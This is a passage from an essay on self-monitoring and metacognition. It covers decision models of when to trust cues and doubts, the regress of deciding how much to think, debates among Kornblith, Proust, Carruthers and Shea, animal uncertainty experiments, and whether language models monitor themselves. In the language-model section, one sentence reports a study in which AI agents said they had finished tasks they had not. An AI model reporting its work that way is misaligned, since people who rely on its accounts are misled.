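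To allow for unequal costs, let P be the probability of A, and let V(A) and V(B) be how much better the right response is than the wrong one when each kind of prey is there. Let r be the probability that the cue is right. Always hunting for A gains P × V(A) on average. Following the cue gains r × [P × V(A) + (1 − P) × V(B)]. The second is larger when

r / (1 − r) > P × V(A) / [(1 − P) × V(B)]

Proust puts this condition in words. The odds that the cue produces the right response must be greater than the ratio of the two states' expected importance, where a state's expected importance is its importance multiplied by its probability. For the bird, the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the cue isn't good enough to follow. If prey B were worth three times as much as prey A, the ratio would fall to 3 and the bird should follow the cue.

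The cue carries information. When it indicates B, the probability of A drops from 90 to 69 per cent. But A is still more likely than B, so the bird should hunt for A.

Feelings of doubt can be useless for the same reason. Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Her doubts are 80 per cent accurate, in that she doubts 8 of her 10 mistakes and 18 of her 90 correct answers. If she reverses every answer she doubts, she will correct 8 mistakes and create 18 new ones, and finish with 80 right. She should stick to her first answers, unless correcting a mistake matters much more than spoiling a correct answer. (If she could look up the answers she doubted instead of reversing them, her doubts might be very useful, because they would save her from looking up the other 74.)

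Godfrey-Smith's condition assumes that the organism can't improve the cue and that being flexible costs nothing in itself. He drops both assumptions in his next chapter, *The signal detection model*. Flexibility does have costs in nature. A blowfly's retina uses 8 per cent of its energy, according to Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*. They include such costs in a model of a jellyfish that can either swim briskly all the time, which protects it from predators, or flee only when it feels a touch. The second strategy is better when

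energy saved by not fleeing needlessly − losses from missed predators > cost of the sensors

Suppose, for illustration, that a predator is present 10 per cent of the time, and that a needless escape does the jellyfish 1 unit of harm and a missed predator does 20. Compared with always escaping, a sensor that is wrong 20 per cent of the time in each situation prevents an average of 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72 units of harm and causes 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.4, so it is worth having if running it does less than 0.32 units of harm. If a missed predator did 40 units of harm, the sensor would cause 0.8, and the jellyfish would be better off without it even if running it did no harm.

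But the jellyfish could use the same sensor and flee at fainter touches, cutting missed predators to 5 per cent while making needless escapes 48 per cent of the time. It would then save about 0.47 and lose 0.2, so the sensor would again be worth having. Turner and colleagues conclude that animals could begin to use information only if they made up for poor sensors by accepting more of one kind of error to reduce the other. A person whose doubts are unreliable can do something similar by acting on slight doubts when a mistake would be very serious.

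Real animals seem to roughly follow Godfrey-Smith's logic. In *What makes information valuable*, McLinn and Stephens (2006) had captive blue jays choose between two stimuli, one of which led to food. A third stimulus signalled which one to choose, and the researchers varied how often the signal was right and how often each choice was correct. The jays used the signal when it was reliable and the correct choice was hard to predict, and ignored it when it was unreliable and the correct choice was predictable. Overall, they ignored the signal somewhat too often. The signal gave information about the food, not about the jays' own judgement, so the experiment shows only that animals can weigh how useful a cue is.

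### Thinking about how much to think

Monitoring takes time and attention, so an agent also has to decide how much of it to do. That decision takes thought too, and this leads to a regress. Thorstad's example is someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year:

1. She has to choose an amount.
2. She can choose it in many ways, such as by a rule of thumb or by a long calculation, so she has to choose a method.
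3. She can choose a method in many ways, so she has to decide how to choose one.
4. She can make that decision in many ways too, and so on.

Each step seems to improve on the previous one by accounting for a downside the previous one left out. But if she has to deal with every step before she can act rationally, she can never act rationally.

Some economists treat the whole infinite series as a single problem and look for its solution. Thorstad objects that the problem becomes less and less like anything a person with limited time could face. A solution may also be hard to find. In a model by the economist Philippe Mongin, one exists only if the person's deliberation always leads to the same action, whatever the world is like, which would make deliberating pointless.

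The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that at some point a person should stop deliberating and accept something good enough. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), which calls the difficulty "Hamlet's problem", also accepts that reasoning at the highest level will be less than optimal. Thorstad agrees that people should stop at some point but thinks the appeal to "good enough" doesn't explain why. People can think at length about what would be good enough and in what order to look at the options, and stopping early doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result.

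Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. Suppose someone booking a hotel decides to take the first room she finds for under $150 within five miles of her conference. The method is sensible because comparing every room would take hours, but it leads her to book a mediocre room at $149 and pass over an excellent one at $100 that is six miles away. Simon would call her booking procedurally rational because she reached it by appropriate deliberation. Thorstad says that the booking was irrational, even though she was rational to choose the method that led to it.

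Once the levels are separate, there is an answer to which room is best whether or not she has settled how to choose a method. People also face only the first few levels, because they can't deliberate at much higher ones. They don't have to reason at the second level either, since feelings of ease or doubt can guide when they think harder.

This is a good answer to the claim that the regress makes rational action impossible. It is less help to someone who wants to know when to stop thinking, because her feelings may be poor guides. The separation also has harsh results. Thorstad imagines a mother so busy finding money for food and school that she takes out a loan she can't repay, and her family loses its home. He thinks she allocated her attention rationally but was irrational to take the loan, because her family can blame her for it. Someone could reply that if she used her limited attention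 as well as anyone could, she made a terrible mistake but does not deserve blame.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treat each step of thinking as an action with benefits and drawbacks. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision, assuming the agent goes on to think as well as possible, minus a penalty for the thinking. The agent should stop thinking and act when no further computation has a positive value.

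The exam candidate can apply this rule to a hard question that she would leave blank because she is only 60 per cent confident of her answer. Suppose that checking her work is equally likely to raise her confidence to 90 per cent or lower it to 30. At 90 per cent she would answer and expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points, and at 30 per cent she would still leave it blank. The check is therefore worth 0.25 points on average, and she should do it if the time is worth less than that to her. But if the check could only move her confidence to 70 or 50 per cent, she would leave the question blank either way, so the check would be worth nothing on its own.

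Working out the value of every possible sequence of computations would take far too long, so Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, valued each computation as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption is false in general. In the exam example, if a second check could take the candidate from 70 to 90 per cent, the first might be worth making, but under this rule she would stop before making it. Even so, their program for the board game Othello soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, but theirs examined significantly fewer.

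Estimating the value of a computation also takes time, so the regress could start again. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, say that fully optimising one's thinking is seldom useful, because deciding how to think is often harder than the original problem. One remedy is to do part of this work in advance, so that the estimates are quick when the agent needs them. Russell and Subramanian go further and look for the program that would perform best overall, given the machine it runs on and the situations it will meet, rather than the best course of thinking for each decision. They call this "bounded optimality".

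For a person, the equivalent might be a rule such as "Leave any question that takes more than three minutes and come back to it at the end." A teacher can test it on many past papers, and a candidate can then follow it without working out whether each extra minute is worthwhile. Somebody still has to decide how long to spend looking for a good rule, so the regress does not disappear. But they decide this once, outside the examination, and the effort is spread over every question the candidate ever answers, which makes it small enough that the regress can be cut short.

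### Checking one fallible judgement with another

An agent that cuts the regress short leaves its highest level of thinking unchecked. Hilary Kornblith argues that philosophers have trusted this level far too much. Boghossian notes in *Reasoning and Reflection* that Wittgenstein and Ryle, among others, had already thought that philosophers over-intellectualise the mind.

Kornblith holds that coming from a reliable process makes a belief good, whether or not the believer has reflected on it. Reflection is another psychological process, with faults of its own. A discussion of his book *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise* quotes his remark that some of the mechanisms of reflection "sometimes act as sub-personal cognitive yes-men". When they do, they make people more confident in what they already believe without making them more likely to be right.

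Confidence of this kind can lead to worse decisions. If the exam candidate thought over her hard answers and talked herself into raising her confidence in them from 60 to 85 per cent, she would write them all down and do worse than if she had not reflected.

Fluency, the ease with which people remember or understand something, is often a reasonable sign of knowledge, because people tend to recall familiar facts quickly. But it can also give them false confidence. In a 1998 study, the psychologists Aaron Benjamin, Robert Bjork and Bennett Schwartz asked people easy general-knowledge questions and, after each answer, had them predict whether they would later recall that answer without seeing the question again. People expected to remember the answers that had come to them quickly, but they remembered more of the ones that had come slowly, probably because they had worked harder to find them.

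Fluency can also mislead people about what others will find difficult. An anagram seems easy to someone who already knows the solution. People can allow for this when they judge how hard the anagram would be for a newcomer, but Ravit Nussinson and Asher Koriat found that they stopped doing so when they had to do another task at the same time. Similarly, people who reason in a hurry can overlook things that matter to the problem and think their answer is right because it came easily.

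These findings support Kornblith's claim that a second look can be as unreliable as the first, but an unreliable check can still be useful. Suppose someone gets 80 out of 100 answers right, then checks each one by a method that is correct 80 per cent of the time, both for right answers and for wrong ones. She will accept 64 of her 80 right answers and only 4 of her 20 wrong ones, so 94 per cent of the answers she accepts will be right. If her check instead accepts 80 per cent of her answers whether they are right or wrong, she will accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Only 80 per cent of the answers she accepts will be right, the same as before she checked, so she will have wasted her effort. Both checks recognise right answers equally well, but only the first tends to catch mistakes.

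The main danger is that a check will share the faults of the thinking it is meant to correct. Someone who rereads her own argument may well repeat her mistake, but someone who re-adds a column of figures from the bottom up may catch an error she made on the way down. The anagram experiment also supports this. People with time to reflect could use what they knew about their situation to correct a misleading feeling of ease.

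Other people can also check a person's self-monitoring. Some of Kornblith's critics object that his evidence is about individuals reflecting alone, and that people who reflect together may do better. A colleague who looks at the same scan may notice what Ana missed, and disagreement gives them both a reason to look again. This helps most when the colleague is likely to make different mistakes. Two clinicians who learned the same bad habit will tend to approve each other's errors.

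Smithies defends reflection differently, by connecting justification with what would survive ideal reflection, so evidence that people reflect badly doesn't refute him. Kornblith doubts that this gives reflection any authority, because someone would still have to show that the reflective point of view matches anything objective. Smithies' appeal to ideal reflection protects a theory of what justifies beliefs, but a person with ordinary powers of reflection can't use it to tell whether a second look will help her.

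Kornblith calls reflection "a mixed bag", sometimes better than unreflective belief, sometimes worse and sometimes the same. He denies only that a thought about a belief has special powers because it is about a belief. So self-monitoring can still be useful, but people have to test each method of checking by its results. If Ben wants to know whether a second look at his scans helps, he can write down his diagnosis before and after each one and compare both diagnoses with the biopsies.

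## Does self-monitoring require thoughts about one's own thoughts?

When Ben compares his diagnoses with the biopsies, he is thinking about his own judgements. But when he orders a test because a scan looks doubtful, he may be acting on a feeling without thinking "I may be wrong". Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether acting on such a feeling is metacognition.

### Concepts of mind or a control loop

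The philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist Josef Perner hold that metacognition proper requires metarepresentation, a thought about a thought. Someone who lacks concepts such as belief, memory and doubt can't have such thoughts. On Carruthers's view, people learn what they believe by interpreting their sensations and feelings in light of what else they know. They use the same ability to work out what other people think, and they can't observe their own beliefs directly. A man who half remembers a name has to recognise what has come to mind as a memory before he can judge how far to trust it.

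Joëlle Proust defends "procedural" metacognition, which works through cues and feelings and needs no thoughts about mental states. In her version of the loop between monitoring and control, the feedback consists of cues such as how quickly and easily things come to mind. Proust points out that this feedback concerns a particular task because that task produced it, so the person doesn't have to work out which mental process the feeling is about. She compares this loop to a servo-mechanism, a device that corrects its own output. Evolution sets up a link between certain cues and the chance of success, and learning adjusts it.

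Proust relies partly on experiments in which monkeys, which show no grasp of what others believe, decline hard tests much as people do. She adds that no species seems to understand minds without being able to monitor itself. If that is right, self-monitoring probably came before the ability to understand minds.

### Feeling that you know a name

Someone who can't recall an actor's name may still feel certain that she knows it, and she is often right. She can't have found this out by looking up the name in her memory, because then she would have recalled it. In 1993 the psychologist Asher Koriat proposed an explanation called the accessibility model. With some details that Proust has added, it works like this:

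1. The person starts to search her memory for the name.
2. Within a moment, the search stirs up some activity. Fragments may come to mind, such as a first letter or the rhythm of the name.
3. If a lot comes quickly, she gets a strong feeling of knowing. If little comes, or it comes slowly, the feeling is weak.
4. A strong feeling leads her to keep searching, and a weak one leads her to give up or ask somebody.
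5. She succeeds or fails, and this adjusts how much activity it takes to produce a strong feeling next time.

The fragments don't have to be correct. If she is looking for a name that begins with T and an S comes strongly to mind, she can feel just as sure that she knows the name. This would be hard to explain if the feeling came from inspecting the name itself.

In *How does metacognition work?*, Proust argues that the useful cues lie in brain activity, not in what the person is thinking about. Her evidence includes recordings from single brain cells in rats that were making perceptual choices. The rats' uncertainty depended on how soon the cells began to fire, how strongly they fired and how coherent their activity was, but not on the stimulus or recent rewards. Proust also explains why the result should be a feeling rather than a sentence-like thought. Feelings vary in strength, so a person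 can adjust her effort by degrees.

Koriat's model makes direct inspection of memory unlikely, but it doesn't refute Carruthers, because the woman could notice that fragments are coming to mind quickly and conclude "I must know this", which is a thought about her own mind. The rats are better evidence for Proust, because nobody supposes that a rat draws that conclusion.

### Doubting yourself or finding the question hard

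Perner replies that a rat or person that skips a question may have judged only that the question is hard, which is a judgement about the question rather than about its own thoughts. Perner compares this to saying "This room is hot". Whether someone says this depends on the state of her body, but she is talking about the room.

In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Langland-Hassan thinks that Proust has no answer to Perner. Proust's book *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013) describes a mechanism with two parts. The first gathers evidence for options A and B until the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold, which triggers the choice. The second raises or lowers the threshold in the light of past successes and failures. Proust says that the second part deals with the agent's confidence. Langland-Hassan replies that we could equally say it deals with difficulty, by learning how hard a question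 can be before answering is no longer worthwhile.

Proust denies that procedural metacognition involves metarepresentation. She says that feelings of doubt represent properties of the underlying neural activity, rather than the agent's own thoughts. Langland-Hassan objects that a machine with no neurons could run the same two-part mechanism, so its second part can't represent neural properties. He also warns against defining metacognition too broadly. If any process that monitors another process counts as metacognitive, then so does swatting a fly, because the brain constantly compares the movement it predicted with the actual movement.

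Proust defines metacognition by its purpose, so she can exclude fly-swatting. Her own example of a control loop that isn't metacognitive is the pupil narrowing in bright light, which protects the eye but doesn't improve the information the person gets. Squinting at a distant sign is metacognitive, because the person squints in order to see better.

Perner's objection is harder to answer in this way, since finding a question hard can also lead someone to look for better information. Proust might point out that a sum can be easy in the morning and hard at midnight, though only the thinker has changed. But a room can also feel cold to someone with a fever, so the fact that a judgement depends on the state of the person who makes it doesn't show that it is about her.

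Langland-Hassan suggests that Proust should concede this point to Perner and explain why a sense of difficulty matters anyway. He starts from the philosopher Gareth Evans's idea that you find out whether you believe it is raining by considering whether it is raining, rather than by looking inward. If you conclude that it is, you can say that you believe it. This "ascent routine" doesn't explain how you discover that you have no opinion about, for example, whether it is raining in San Francisco, because no fact about the weather there would settle whether you have one. Langland-Hassan proposes another rule: if a question is very difficult, believe that you don't know the answer. You need a concept of knowledge to follow this rule but not to notice the difficulty, so procedural monitoring would be one component of conceptual monitoring.

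In her book, Proust calls ascent routines shallow and treats the two kinds of metacognition as separate abilities. But she comes close to Langland-Hassan's view in earlier work, where she suggested that people use language to recode feelings such as ease and doubt, and that this recoding produces thoughts about their own minds. Langland-Hassan also asks what those thoughts let anyone do that procedural monitoring and a few simple rules would not. He knows of no nonverbal experiment that tests for any such added ability.

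### One system to regulate and another to report

Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, try to accommodate both kinds. They first distinguish information about a mental process from a representation of it. Suppose a group of brain cells represents the length of a line by their average firing rate. The variation among the cells indicates how reliable the estimate is, but it is only information if nothing in the brain responds to it. If the brain gives the estimate less weight when the cells vary more, it is representing the estimate's reliability, and Shea and colleagues call this metacognition.

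Shea and colleagues borrow the distinction between fast, automatic processes (system 1) and slow, conscious ones that depend on working memory (system 2). System 1 metacognition regulates processing within a single agent, often without the agent's awareness. For example, people slow down after errors they don't notice, and one neurological patient adapted to the difficulty of a task although she felt no mental effort. System 2 metacognition makes some of this information conscious, so that a person can say "I'm sure" or "I'm doubtful". They think its function is to help people coordinate with one another.

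Reporting is only part of what system 2 metacognition does. A person can also use it to work out what a feeling means and what to do about it, or to estimate her confidence from several weak cues. This makes self-monitoring teachable. For example, someone naming as many animals as possible will eventually get stuck. A friend can tell her to go through farm animals, then pets, and she can do this whenever she gets stuck again.

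This proposal implies that Carruthers and Perner are wrong that metacognition requires concepts, because system 1 metacognition doesn't use them. It also implies that Proust is wrong to deny that system 1 metacognition represents the agent's own thinking. The disagreement about the word "metacognition" matters less once we know which processes each side has in mind.

Shea and colleagues admit that the evidence for their proposal is limited. The proposal fits the finding that people sometimes correct an error without becoming aware of it, but the finding could also arise if a single signal drives both corrections and reports and is sometimes too weak to reach awareness. Their predictions would provide a better test. If two people are learning a new joint task, giving them something else to keep in mind should worsen their confidence reports and their teamwork, but do little harm to the automatic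 adjustments each makes alone.

### Drawing a conclusion

Reasoning is harder to explain without thoughts about thoughts, because when someone draws a conclusion, one thought seems to do more than cause another. Boghossian imagines a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, finds himself thinking that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but it doesn't seem to him that there is suffering because he is having fun, or that his having fun shows that there is suffering. Suppose instead that a woman knows that Maya is either a doctor or a lawyer, learns that Maya is not a doctor, and concludes that Maya is a lawyer. The conclusion seems to her to follow. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea asks what makes the two cases different.

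The validity of an inference doesn't determine whether it seems right to the person considering it. Michael Dummett noted that someone can understand every line of a correct mathematical proof and still not see why one line follows from the line before. People can also be comfortable with invalid steps. Many would reason that wood floats if it is less dense than water, that wood does float, and that it must therefore be less dense. The conclusion is true, but the premises don't guarantee it.

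Boghossian's answer is that the woman *takes* her conclusion to follow from her premises. If this means that she believes it follows, there is a regress:

1. She believes that her premises support the conclusion that Maya is a lawyer.
2. This belief is now one more premise.
3. She therefore needs to believe that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion.
4. That belief is a premise too, and so on without end.

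Boghossian tries to avoid this by saying that the belief stays in the background until somebody challenges her. Shea replies that a background belief can't explain a difference that she notices at the time, and that many ordinary reasoners couldn't state the belief if challenged. Kornblith's account doesn't require such a belief. He says that reasoning differs from mere reaction because it is flexible and adapts to new information. Shea objects that this only separates more sophisticated patterns of thought from less sophisticated ones, and doesn't explain why one step seems to follow and another doesn't.

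His own proposal is that a "feeling of reliability" accompanies each step. When the woman has her premises in mind, they trigger both a tendency to draw the conclusion and this feeling. If the feeling is strong, she moves on and hardly notices it. If it is weak, she may hesitate, hold the conclusion with less confidence or think again.

Two inferences about coloured cards show the contrast:

- If the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. It is green at the top. So it is red at the bottom.
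- If the card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. It is not yellow at the bottom. So it is not blue at the top.

Both inferences are valid, but most people find the one about the green card smoother and trust it more. Shea thinks experience produces such differences. A pattern of reasoning comes to feel less reliable if it leads to contradictions or disappointed expectations, or if other people object to it. For example, most of us would happily assume that for any description there is a set of exactly the things that fit it. Philosophy students become warier of assuming this once they learn that it generates contradictions.

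The feeling doesn't restart the regress, because it isn't another premise and the thinker doesn't have to evaluate it before relying on it. Shea requires only that the feeling in fact be reliable, as Sosa does for animal knowledge. Based on research on similar feelings, he expects it to track good reasoning not very well, but well enough to be useful.

Shea has a convincing way to stop the regress, but he has not shown what separates drawing a conclusion from merely being caused to have it, and he doesn't entirely claim to. He accepts that the feeling can't by itself turn a mental event into something the thinker does. He also allows for a second gloomy man, who really does infer that there is suffering but has only a weak sense that it follows. Ease of thought doesn't mark the boundary either, since "salt" effortlessly brings "pepper" to mind without anyone drawing a conclusion. Shea treats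 free association as a separate activity, but then something other than the feeling must make it separate.

The evidence is also indirect. Psychologists have measured how confident people are in their conclusions, which depends on how plausible the conclusion sounds as well as on how they reached it. No experiment that Shea cites isolates a feeling about the step itself. So he offers only a plausible account of how people could monitor their reasoning without thinking about it.

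### Language models

There is a similar dispute about large language models. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, say that these models lack metacognition entirely. In their view, nothing inside a model registers uncertainty, and it outputs "I'm not sure" only because that is a likely string of words.

Newer measurements count against this. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, had ten fairly small models predict how accurately they would answer multiple-choice questions. Before training, the predictions had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, predictions read from the models' internal activity reached a correlation of 0.73 on new topics. These predictions tracked accuracy near the training material, but further from it they tracked how consistently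 a model favoured one option, so they missed errors that the model made consistently. Koriat's misleading fragments cause the same kind of mistake.

These predictions didn't guide any answers, because the trained versions could no longer answer questions. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, count monitoring as metacognitive only if it is available for later evaluation or control. Much research uses a looser standard. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, found conflicting results and no agreed definition. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, conclude that models monitor themselves to a limited extent, with less evidence that they act on the results. In one study, AI agents reported that they had completed tasks when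 they had not. Engineers can add separate programs that check an agent's work and trigger corrections. "Entirely" is therefore too strong, at least for monitoring, though control is weaker.

### What the arguments for rationality need

The arguments from better performance require only procedural metacognition. Ana's doubts improve her results whether or not she thinks "I am doubtful". Proust's definition of rationality, under which an agent must revise strategies that fail, also requires only procedural metacognition. Some of an agent's monitoring must be procedural, or the regress of checks would never end.

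The arguments from higher-order evidence require more than cues or a rule for difficult questions. If Amelia, the pilot at 11,000 feet, is short of oxygen, her sums may still come to her quickly and seem easy, so every cue in Koriat's model could be favourable even though her answer is wrong. Langland-Hassan's rule for difficult questions won't help her, because the question doesn't seem difficult. The altimeter gives her a reason for doubt only because she did the calculation herself, so she has to think about her own thinking to see that reason.

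Her case also suggests an answer to Langland-Hassan's question about what such thoughts add. A pilot who can think "I may be getting this wrong" can respond to a threat to her judgement the first time she hears of it, even if she feels fine. An instructor could instead train pilots to feel uneasy about any sum they do above 10,000 feet, and they would then react correctly without thinking about their own minds, but the instructor would have to foresee the danger.

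Ben needs the same ability if he is to learn immediately from the hospital's record, because he has to understand that it records his own judgements.

Reflectivists such as McDowell say that a rational believer must be able to ask whether her reasons are good, so their view also requires thoughts about thoughts. Shea agrees that full responsibility for one's beliefs takes concepts such as belief, reliability and justification. He adds that reflecting on a bad habit of reasoning does little lasting good unless it also changes how the habit feels. Nobody has time to examine every step in the middle of a conversation, so a person who has rejected a bad inference on reflection will make it again when talking unless something about it now makes her pause.

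## Which animals and young children can tell when they may be wrong?

Monkeys and two-year-olds can't say that they doubt themselves, so researchers have to infer from their behaviour whether they sense that they may be wrong. Philosophers who tie rationality to self-monitoring have different abilities in mind, and an experiment can show one without the others. An animal corrects an error if it drops a belief that turns out to be false. It senses uncertainty if it acts differently when it is less likely to be right. It assesses its evidence if it gives up a belief because the evidence was bad, even though nothing has shown the belief to be false.

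### Declining a hard trial

In 1995 the psychologist David Smith and his colleagues trained a dolphin to touch one paddle when it heard a tone of 2,100 hertz and another when it heard a lower tone. A third paddle let it skip the trial. The dolphin skipped mostly when the tone was only slightly below 2,100 hertz, where it made most of its mistakes. Rhesus monkeys behaved similarly when they had to judge whether a box on a screen contained many dots or few.

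The dolphin may only have learned which tones to avoid, even though its behaviour looks like doubt. Answering often had bad results when the tone was just below 2,100 hertz, so the dolphin could learn to skip those trials without sensing anything about its own judgement.

Memory tests make this explanation less likely, because a picture looks the same whether or not the animal will remember it. In 2001 Robert Hampton showed two rhesus monkeys a picture, removed it, and after a delay let them take a test or decline it. The test was to pick out the picture from a set of four. A right answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned a less appealing food pellet. On some trials they had to take the test. Both monkeys scored higher on the tests they chose than on the compulsory ones, as they would if they declined when they had forgotten the picture. They also declined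 more often after longer delays and when Hampton had shown them no picture.

Pigeons mostly failed a similar test by Inman and Shettleworth in 1999. When the safe option appeared with the test, they did slightly better on the tests they chose than on compulsory ones. When they had to decide before the test appeared, they did no better.

The timing of the safe option matters because of "response competition". As Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) explain in their review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, an animal that has forgotten the answer has little urge to choose any picture, so it may choose the safe option by default. This can't happen if it has to decide whether to take the safe option before it sees the test or after it has answered.

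Monkeys and apes also succeed when they have to judge an answer after giving it. Morgan and colleagues had rhesus monkeys answer a memory question and then bet on their answer. A low bet always earned a small reward, while a high bet earned more after a right answer and lost a lot after a wrong one. The monkeys generally bet high when they were right, and bet low more often when they were wrong. Beran and colleagues gave chimpanzees a memory test at a computer but delivered the food for right answers somewhere else. A chimpanzee that didn't get there in time lost the food. Before they knew the result, the chimpanzees set off for the food more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Children aged three to five did the same in a similar test.

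### Habits, weak beliefs and feelings

Researchers have tried to rule out learned avoidance in several ways. Some held back all rewards and penalties until the end of a batch of trials, so the animals couldn't easily link a penalty to a particular stimulus. Others gave monkeys a new task and found that the animals kept skipping the trials they would probably have failed.

Capuchin monkeys readily learned to give a third answer, "medium", for boxes with a middling number of dots, but they rarely skipped trials when they had the option, even when mistakes brought penalties. If skipping were only a learned reaction to middling boxes, capuchins should have found it about as easy as answering "medium". The comparison isn't perfect, because a correct "medium" earned food and skipping didn't. Subias and colleagues nevertheless report a consensus that simple association can't fully explain how primates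 behave in these tests. They add that people may also rely on outside cues to judge how sure to be, so an animal's use of such cues shouldn't automatically be taken as evidence that it lacks metacognition.

In a 2008 paper, Peter Carruthers explained animals' choices by supposing that they have beliefs and desires of different strengths, not just habits. A monkey that sees a box with a middling number of dots weakly believes that it contains many, and about as weakly believes that it contains few. It therefore has only a weak desire to give either answer, and its desire to avoid a penalty is stronger. All these beliefs are about the dots, and the monkey never thinks about its own beliefs. He and Williams later added that animals may also be reacting to anxiety or to how risky a choice seems.

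This works well for the basic task, where a monkey needs to know only how likely its answer is to be right. If it believes to degree 0.6 that a box contains many dots, then 0.6 is already its estimate of how likely the answer "many" is to be right.

But Carruthers's account has trouble explaining why monkeys' confidence can change when their accuracy doesn't. Ferrigno and colleagues found that the contrast of the pictures in a memory task affected how confident rhesus monkeys were but not how often they were right. Miyamoto and colleagues temporarily switched off parts of monkeys' frontal cortex, which made them worse at judging their answers but no worse at the memory test. If a monkey's bet depended only on the strength of the belief behind its answer, it should be hard to change its bets without also changing its accuracy.

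Monkeys therefore probably estimate how well they are doing through a process partly separate from the one that produces their answers. Carruthers can still reply that this process gives them an expectation about food, not a thought about their memory, and none of these experiments rules that out. But the experiments do show that monkeys sense uncertainty, which is enough for what Proust calls procedural metacognition.

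### Checking before choosing

An animal can also show doubt by looking for more information. Call and Carpenter devised a task in which an experimenter puts food in one of several tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen. The animal can bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all looked more often when they hadn't seen where the food went.

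When researchers made looking more effortful, the apes cut down on unnecessary looks but kept making the necessary ones, which suggests they weren't simply looking around until they saw food. Capuchins cut down on both kinds of look. In another study, capuchins peered into transparent tubes and into bent ones that could never show them the food. The only study of lemurs that Subias and colleagues know of found no sign of self-monitoring.

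In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain and colleagues (2022) tested what apes and children do when their evidence conflicts. Each looked through the side windows of two boxes and chose the one that seemed to hold the larger reward. The experimenters then turned the boxes to reveal other windows, some with lenses that made the rewards look larger or smaller, so that the other box seemed better. Apes and five-year-olds often responded to the conflict by peeking in from the top before they chose again, but three-year-olds did not. In a second experiment, a partner pointed to the other box. Children of both ages then tended to check, while chimpanzees ignored the disagreement.

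O'Madagain and colleagues conclude that the apes and children were examining the reasons for their beliefs. The result is good evidence that they sensed uncertainty but weaker evidence that they assessed reasons, because an ape with two conflicting impressions of which reward is larger could simply be unsure and look again.

### Trading a guess for a smaller reward

An animal that guesses where food is might not realise it is guessing. Leahy and Carey suggested that animals and infants, who have no words for possibility, imagine one outcome and treat it as fact. This would explain why chimpanzees did badly in an earlier task with three cups. One cup certainly held food, and so did one of the other two, but the chimpanzees chose the certain cup no more often than chance.

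Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, tested 12 chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo, though not all took part in every experiment. An experimenter put a grape under one of two cups, either in view or behind a screen, and the chimpanzee chose a cup. The experimenter then replaced the other cup with half a grape and let the chimpanzee choose again. A chimpanzee that treated its guess as fact would take the half grape equally often whether or not it had seen where the whole one went.

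In a second experiment, the experimenter always used the screen but put out either one cup or two. With one cup, the chimpanzee could be sure where the grape was without seeing it put there. In the last two experiments, the screen always hid two cups, and the experimenter revealed what was under the unchosen cup before offering the half grape. The table gives the average of the individual chimpanzees' rates in three of the four experiments.

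| What the chimpanzee had to go on | Chimpanzees | Took the half grape |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the grape go under a cup | 9 | 11% |
| Two cups behind a screen | 9 | 53% |
| One cup behind a screen | 10 | about 10% |
| Two cups behind a screen, second experiment | 10 | 37% |
| The other cup was empty | 9 | 13% |
| The other cup had held the grape | 9 | 71% |

A guess between two cups has an even chance of winning a whole grape, so it wins half a grape on average. A chimpanzee that wanted as much grape as possible would have no reason to prefer keeping its cup or taking half a grape instead when guessing, but should always keep its cup when sure. The first experiment fits this closely, and all nine chimpanzees took the half grape more often when they were guessing. In the second experiment, three of the ten made no distinction between guessing and being sure.

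The table leaves out the third experiment, in which Jones and Call put the half grape where the other cup had been. The eight chimpanzees showed no significant difference overall, although one of them, Velu, chose correctly on all 24 trials. In the fourth experiment, Jones and Call put the half grape in a new position, and the chimpanzees did much better. They still kept their own cup 29 per cent of the time after the grape had come from under the other one.

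The first two experiments show that chimpanzees sense uncertainty about a choice they have already made, and the fourth shows that most can correct a wrong guess by inference, without looking under their own cup. A chimpanzee could do all this without thinking about its guess as a guess, by treating the grape as equally likely to be under either cup and changing those odds when it sees under one of them. Jones and Call accept that the chimpanzees may have been adjusting probabilities this way instead of reasoning deductively.

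### Distrusting a source

Melis and Monsó (2023) argue in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* that it would be more telling to test whether animals respond to undermining defeaters, which are reasons to distrust one's evidence, such as a sign that an informant is unreliable. They think an animal could show in this way that it can judge its evidence, as people usually do by answering the question "Why do you believe that?"

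A gazelle that hears a rustle and runs from a waterhole is responding only to evidence about whether a predator is near. Melis and Monsó say that responding to an undermining defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports a belief, requires thinking about evidence but not about thoughts.

An animal could also stop following a bad source because it was tired of being disappointed. Melis and Monsó therefore look for stricter evidence that the animal distrusts the bad source the first time they meet in a new setting, but still trusts a reliable source there.

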